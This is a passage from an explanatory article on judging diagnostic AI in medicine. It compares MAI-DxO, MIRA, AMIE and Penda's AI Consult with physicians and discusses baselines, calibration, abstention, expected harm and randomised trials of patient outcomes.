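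The *Science* version adds physicians who could look things up. The results appear in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report on the publication.

| | Preprint, 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 85.5% (most accurate version) | 83% |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with textbooks and internet search | Not tested | 36% |

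Access to references is associated with a 14-point rise in the physicians' scores, which closes about a quarter of the 61-point gap and leaves a gap of 47 points. The restriction on references was therefore a handicap, but not the main reason the physicians scored so low. Internet access could also have inflated their scores if any of them came across the published case.

The choice of baseline also changes how the result is reported. The South Korean report described MAI-DxO as up to 3.7 times as accurate as physicians, which is 83% divided by 22%. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) gives the figure as "more than twice", which fits the 36% baseline. The headline of *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) compares the system with "real doctors",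 although the summary below it specifies generalists and a controlled simulation.

### Generalists on cases chosen for difficulty

A generalist who diagnoses 22% of these cases would correctly diagnose a larger share of ordinary patients. The journal rarely publishes cases that most physicians would solve at once, because they have little to teach its readers. Nori and colleagues make the same point about their physicians' low scores. They add that SDBench contains no patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition, so it cannot measure false alarms.

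The effect on a whole practice depends on how common such difficult cases are. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they make up 1 in 100 patients. A system that diagnoses 83% of them instead of 36% would raise overall accuracy by:

0.01 × (83 − 36) = 0.47 percentage points

If the same system were one point less accurate than the physician on the other 99 patients, that would lower overall accuracy by 0.99 points, about twice the gain. SDBench measures performance on the one patient but not on the other 99. The gain could still be very important to someone who has gone years without a diagnosis.

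The test also leaves out referral, which is what a generalist would normally do with such a patient. A family physician who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who arranges the biopsy and makes the diagnosis. In SDBench, the physician has to name the cancer without help, and a good referral earns no points. The South Korean report cites the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams handle cases this difficult in hospitals.

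Nori and colleagues accept that no single physician could be expected to master the whole range of cases, and they ask whether MAI-DxO should be compared with an individual or with a hospital's full team of generalists and specialists. They did not test a team, so their result shows that MAI-DxO diagnoses more accurately than a single generalist, but not whether it diagnoses more accurately than a hospital team.

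A second set of cases in the *Science* study is closer to ordinary hospital work. According to the South Korean report, it uses data on patients admitted through American emergency departments, and MAI-DxO scored 80% while physicians scored 47%. MAI-DxO did about as well as on the journal cases, but the physicians did better than those who worked on the journal cases, even those who had references, and the gap narrowed to 33 points. That is still much larger than MIRA's lead, so the difficulty of the journal cases cannot account for all of MAI-DxO's advantage. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes.

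### Four possible comparators

"More accurate than physicians" can refer to four different comparisons. Each is relevant to a different decision.

| Comparator | Decision it informs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone, working from a file | Whether a model could help where a physician has no references or colleagues | Few physicians normally work this way |
| Physicians with their usual resources | Whether the model adds anything to current practice | "Usual" differs between hospitals and changes over time |
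| Physicians with the model | Whether to give physicians the model, or let the model work alone | The result depends on training and on how the software presents the answer |
| The clinicians who treated the patient | Whether the model would have improved on the care that patients received | Their conclusion often supplies the reference diagnosis |

MIRA's physicians and those in the SDBench preprint belong mainly in the first row. The group that scored 36% is closer to the second row, although the textbooks and search engine it could use are only part of what a hospital offers. Nori et al. list colleagues, language models and electronic records with built-in care guidelines among the tools that physicians can normally use.

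Researchers have good reasons to test physicians alone. Physicians who can search the internet may find the published case or copy an AI's answer, and copying would turn the study into a comparison of two AI systems. A fixed set of conditions is also easier for another team to repeat. In the MIRA study, testing physicians alone was also fair because MIRA had no access to medical literature either.

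For some patients, a physician working alone is also the realistic alternative to a model. Nori and colleagues point to clinicians in remote and poorly equipped places, who may have no specialist to call. A model that diagnoses more accurately than an unaided generalist could be valuable there, if the tests it relies on are available.

The physician baseline is misleading when it is used to represent care at a well-staffed hospital. Physicians there work with colleagues, and much of their skill is knowing when to ask for help. If they can't consult anyone during the test, it measures their memory and reasoning, not how accurately the department diagnoses patients.

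The resources physicians usually use also change over time. Many physicians now consult language models, so a hospital that measured its staff under normal conditions in 2026 might be testing physicians who already use one. If so, a new system's lead over physicians without AI would overstate what it adds to current practice.

### Physicians who use the model

Several randomised trials have tested physicians with and without a model on written cases. The first trials used GPT-4, which far stronger models have since replaced, so the scores from those trials are now mainly of historical interest.

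In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had 50 physicians work through up to six cases in an hour. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The score covered reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

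In this trial, the model outperformed physicians, but giving physicians the model did not make them significantly better. Either finding could have been the headline, and both are accurate because they are based on different comparisons. A hospital that intended to keep physicians in charge would have learned more from the second.

A related trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with only their usual references and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 improved physicians' performance on these decisions, although it had made no clear difference on another kind of task.

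How physicians work with the model can also affect their accuracy. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own assessment of a case and then compared it with the physician's. Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for physicians with only the usual references. The model alone scored about 90%. The model helped physicians much more than in the 2024 diagnostic trial, perhaps because the software showed where they and the model disagreed, though the trials also differed in cases and participants.

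None of the three trials involved patients under the physicians' care. A physician in such a trial faces no consequences for accepting a wrong suggestion, and may be more or less willing to accept one than when treating a patient. Trials in which physicians treat patients are needed to find out.

### The clinicians who treated the patient

Comparing the model with the clinicians who treated the patient avoids the disadvantage physicians have when they work from a file, but someone must then decide which side was right. In MIMIC-CDM and the MIRA study, the treating team would score close to 100% by definition, because its conclusion is the reference diagnosis.

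Doctronic, an American company that offers AI medical consultations, made a comparison of this kind in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025). In 500 consecutive remote urgent-care visits, the company's system interviewed each patient, and a board-certified clinician also saw them. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%.

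Agreement between the AI and the clinician does not show that either was right. If both mistook a blood clot for a strained muscle, the visit would count as a match. A match is also weaker evidence of accuracy if the clinician had already read the AI's conclusion. To try to settle the disagreements, the study used expert reviewers, who favoured the AI in 36.1% of the discordant cases and the clinician in 9.3%, and rated the two as equivalent in the rest. But the reviewers judged the written account of a visit, not what later happened to the patient, so a clinician would get no credit for noticing something in the patient's manner without writing it down.

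Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and the company benefits from a favourable result. The study also used a language model for part of the scoring. Microsoft has a similar interest in MAI-DxO, but the reference diagnosis in its study does not depend on the physicians being tested. The Doctronic study would be stronger if an independent team followed the patients for several weeks and identified each patient's condition without knowing what the AI or the clinician had concluded.

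## Whether higher accuracy improves care

The fifth premise is that a model's additional correct diagnoses would lead to better decisions and better health for patients. Several studies with patients or members of the public have tested parts of this premise.

### How a more accurate system can do more harm

Diagnostic accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, however much harm it could cause. If a physician misses a perforation, a hole in the wall of the bowel or appendix, the patient can die from the delay in treatment. Mistaking an upset stomach for appendicitis may lead only to an unnecessary scan and a night in hospital.

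Expected harm takes the difference into account. It adds up, over all kinds of error, how often each occurs multiplied by how bad it is:

expected harm per patient = Σ (frequency of the error × severity of the error)

The table applies this formula to two hypothetical systems that each diagnose the same 1,000 people with abdominal pain. One unit of harm is an unnecessary scan and night in hospital.

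| Kind of error | Severity | Errors by system A | Harm from A | Errors by system B | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed perforation | 100 | 8 | 800 | 1 | 100 |
| Missed appendicitis without perforation | 10 | 12 | 120 | 14 | 140 |
| Minor illness mistaken for a serious one | 1 | 60 | 60 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | | 80 | 980 | 140 | 365 |

System A is more accurate, at 92% compared with 86%, but does 2.7 times as much harm because it misses seven more perforations. The severities are value judgements, and people may reasonably choose others. With the other two severities unchanged, A does more harm if a missed perforation is judged worse than about 12 unnecessary nights in hospital.

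Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in emergency admissions, where the small model they trained had a higher overall score than Claude Opus 4.8 but missed dangerous conditions far more often. The published comparison of MIRA with physicians gives the number of errors each made but not how dangerous those errors were.

Accuracy also doesn't measure harm done in reaching a diagnosis. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the physicians. The extra tests were mostly blood tests, which carry little risk, but an abnormal result can lead to riskier tests.

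### Calibration and abstention

A single diagnosis hides how likely the alternatives are. Suppose a model gives a patient a 95% probability of gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and a 5% probability of a perforation. Its best answer is "gastritis", which will usually be right. But with the severities above, sending the patient home without a scan has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, while ordering the scan has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If the scan would find any perforation in time, it is the better choice whenever the probability of a perforation is above:

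1 ÷ (1 + 100) = about 1%

This reasoning requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 diagnoses that a well-calibrated model makes with 70% confidence, about 70 are correct. An overconfident model might put the probability of a perforation at 0.1% when 5% of such patients have one, and so advise against the scan. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in calibration.

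A model can also abstain, handing the case to a clinician when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 551 MIRA cases without pancreatic cancer. They ran their agent five times on each case and measured how consistent its diagnoses were. In a random pair of one correctly diagnosed case and one misdiagnosed case, the correctly diagnosed case has the higher consistency about 86% of the time. With the model's internal probabilities in place of consistency, the figure is about 75%.

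The team then kept only the agent's answers with a consistency score of at least 0.90. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the case | 272 | 269 | 3 | 98.9% |
| Agent hands the case over | 279 | 230 | 49 | 82.4% |
| All cases | 551 | 499 | 52 | 90.6% |

Abstention moved almost all the errors into the half of the cases that a clinician would review, but the clinician might not correct them. The agent was right in 82% of the cases it handed over, while the board-certified physicians in the MIRA study correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample from the same seven diseases. A physician who replaced the agent's answers with their own might therefore lower accuracy. Handing over a case is more likely to help if the physician can do something the agent can't, such as examine the patient again.

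Checking for consistency also can't catch an error the agent makes every time, although some of these apparent errors come from the record. In one case, the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of a small fatty pouch on the colon that usually heals without surgery. The radiology report supported this, but the reference diagnosis was diverticulitis because the billing system had no separate code for appendagitis.

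### From a correct answer to a better outcome

A correct answer has to pass through four steps before it helps a patient:

1. It arrives before the decision. A warning about a drug is of little use once the patient has taken it home.
2. The clinician or patient believes it when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong.
3. It changes a decision. If the physician was already going to order a scan, a correct suspicion of appendicitis adds nothing.
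4. The new decision helps. Some illnesses get better without treatment, and others get worse despite it.

The MIRA comparison can illustrate the second step. In 48 of the 311 cases, only MIRA was right, and in 18, only the board-certified physician was. Suppose the physicians had seen MIRA's answers and accepted a share *r* of the 48 right ones and a share *w* of the 18 wrong ones. Their accuracy would have changed by:

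(48r − 18w) ÷ 311

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in the physicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | +15.4 points |
| All | All | +9.6 points |
| Half | Half | +4.8 points |
| Half | All | +1.9 points |
| 30% | All | −1.2 points |

Physicians with perfect judgement about when to trust MIRA would have reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for MIRA alone. Physicians who trusted it at the wrong times could have done worse than without it. These outcomes are hypothetical because the physicians never saw MIRA's answers, but the trials of GPT-4 on written cases also found that physicians who use a model more accurate than they are do not automatically match its accuracy.

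### Three kinds of study in live care

Retrospective tests can't measure any of the four steps, since the care is already over. Researchers use three main designs to study a model during care.

| Design | What happens | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model runs on current patients, but nobody treating them sees its answers | Accuracy with the information available at the time | Whether clinicians would use the answers |
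| Observational roll-out | Clinicians or patients use the model, and researchers record what happens | Whether it fits into the work, whether people use it, and common problems | Whether patients would have done as well without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinicians have the model | Whether it changes care or outcomes on average | Rare harms, and effects in other places |

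Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early roll-out in which clinicians had to click a button to get advice, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda audited 100 of the model's responses and found none that were harmful, but the roll-out had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients benefited.

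The second version of AI Consult had a "shadow mode", which produced and stored alerts without showing them to the clinician, as in a silent trial. Penda used this mode for clinicians without access to the tool, to find out which alerts they would have received.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

An experiment with people who have no medical training shows most clearly how accuracy can be lost between a model's answer and a person's decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios. In one, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

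Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action. Four others, working separately, listed the relevant conditions. The team randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. The team also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions without a participant involved.

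| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. About a quarter of the models' correct answers never came up in the conversations, and participants left about half of the rest out of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using the models. Participants using the models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

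The team read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and participants supplied more later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The right suggestion was also hard to pick out, because the models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were relevant.

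Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models simulating the participants. The models being tested did better with these simulated users than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. This is a reason to be cautious about MIRA's score with simulated patients, although the physicians in the MIRA study questioned the same simulator.

The participants were acting out a scenario. Someone in real pain may describe it more fully and take the advice more seriously. The three models are also old by now, and a newer one might ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate when given complete information and yet provide no benefit to its users.

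### AMIE with patients in Boston

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, it matched or outperformed primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested it with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic.

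Between April and November 2025, 100 adults talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis.

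AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and was the first for 55. AMIE would therefore have scored 56% under a rule that counts only the first answer, as in MIMIC-CDM.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. AMIE's good performance with actors largely carried over to real patients, but its lead over physicians did not. But the comparison was uneven, because AMIE had only a text conversation while the clinicians could examine the patient and order tests.

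AMIE's list may also have helped the clinicians, which could bias the reference diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a clinician read "sinusitis" on AMIE's list, agreed and wrote it down, the internists would later have found it in the record, and AMIE would have been scored as correct partly because of its own suggestion. This would be incorporation bias in the strict sense, which the retrospective tests avoid.

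The study also gives some evidence about the first and third steps. In 16 (27%) of the 60 questionnaires they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment. In 57% of the other 44, they thought the output had probably or definitely changed what they did. Nobody was assigned to go without AMIE, so the study can't show whether these changes helped.

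No conversation had to be stopped for safety reasons, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3.6%. The clinic's staff had already excluded emergencies, and patients had to speak English and own a computer, so the study mostly left out the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

At Penda, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom and colleagues tested the second version of AI Consult in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

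AI Consult uses GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, but in a much narrower role, and the clinician makes every decision. It reads the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern. The clinician can choose whether to open a yellow alert but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

Much of the work went into timing. Penda first considered checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The team therefore set AI Consult to run whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes. Responses became slow once many clinicians were using it at once, and the team had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

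Clinicians also ignored many correct warnings. In the first month, those with AI Consult left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those whose alerts were generated but hidden. Penda then coached clinicians, shared examples from colleagues and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved. That rate fell substantially. The underlying model, GPT-4o, had not changed, so the improvement came from how the clinics used it.

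Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors 13% less common. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

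These ratings depend on what clinicians wrote down. AI Consult prompts them to add missing details, and the largest improvement, a 32% reduction in errors, was in history-taking. Some of that reduction probably reflects fuller notes about the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

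### A randomised trial with treatment failure as the outcome

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial designed to measure patient outcomes, run by another team that included three researchers from the earlier study. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

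| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The unadjusted rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The estimate is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

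The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Treatment failure was rarer than the team had expected, which made a small effect hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, a trial would need about 17,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

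Experts also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult, and treatment plans improved by about the same amount. The team calls this strong evidence of better care. But the evidence is stronger for better notes than for better treatment, because the team found no significant difference in nearly all the specific decisions it checked, such as the correct use of antibiotics and the treatment of high blood pressure. Clinicians with AI Consult did classify fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes (50%, compared with 54%). The team suggests that this may be because the model had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes.

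A review of 1,000 red alerts helps explain where the benefit may have been lost. Experts considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28.4% of cases. The trial did not include the incentives Penda used to encourage uptake in the earlier study.

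The fourth step may have mattered even more. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure within two weeks, so even perfect diagnoses could have helped only the few who would otherwise have done badly in that time. A correct diagnosis may make far more difference to someone with a perforated appendix, but the Nairobi trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, so it didn't measure how much.

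Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart during a visit when AI Consult was checking her work. She said she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. This case shows that an answer can pass through all four steps, but only the comparison between groups can show how often this happens and whether other patients are harmed.

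No treatment-related safety problems emerged in the trial. The model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, though that saving may not also cover installing and maintaining the software. The clinics already had regular audits and good digital records, so places with weaker care may have more to gain.

### Studies still to come

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a trial by Google and Included Health, an American healthcare provider. It will compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice in remote consultations across the United States. Google has since said the study has started. The trial can provide the comparison group that the Boston study of AMIE lacked.

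Randomised studies do not always compare AI with ordinary care. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people to discuss their symptoms with one of five experimental AI agents. This design can show which agent works best, but not whether any of them is better than ordinary care.

Microsoft plans a prospective study of MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess but has given no start date. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. This avoids the problem in the AMIE study, where clinicians read the AI's list first. As described, the study would measure accuracy with real patients but not whether those patients do better.

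### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

Reporting guidelines list the information researchers should publish so that others can judge a study. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for studies of language models in healthcare. Two older guidelines, for AI in live care, list information that a retrospective score mostly lacks. DECIDE-AI (2022), for small early studies, covers how clinicians used the system, how closely they followed it, and what errors and harms occurred. CONSORT-AI (2020), for randomised trials, covers the exact version of the system, how it handles missing or poor-quality data, and how its output contributed to decisions.

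Registering a trial in advance also makes it harder to present a favourable secondary result as the main one. Agweyu and colleagues registered theirs and reported treatment failure as the primary outcome. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centres involved, gave its announcement a more positive headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), but reported in the text that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

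Regulators consider a product's purpose as well as its accuracy. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. A system that acts without a clinician could not meet this condition. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation generally requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and works as intended, and to monitor it after it goes on sale.

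Zhang and colleagues point out that regulators also want control over changes to AI software after its approval. This is a practical problem for language models because companies replace them often. Halfway through the AMIE study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. The team expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure combines results from both models.
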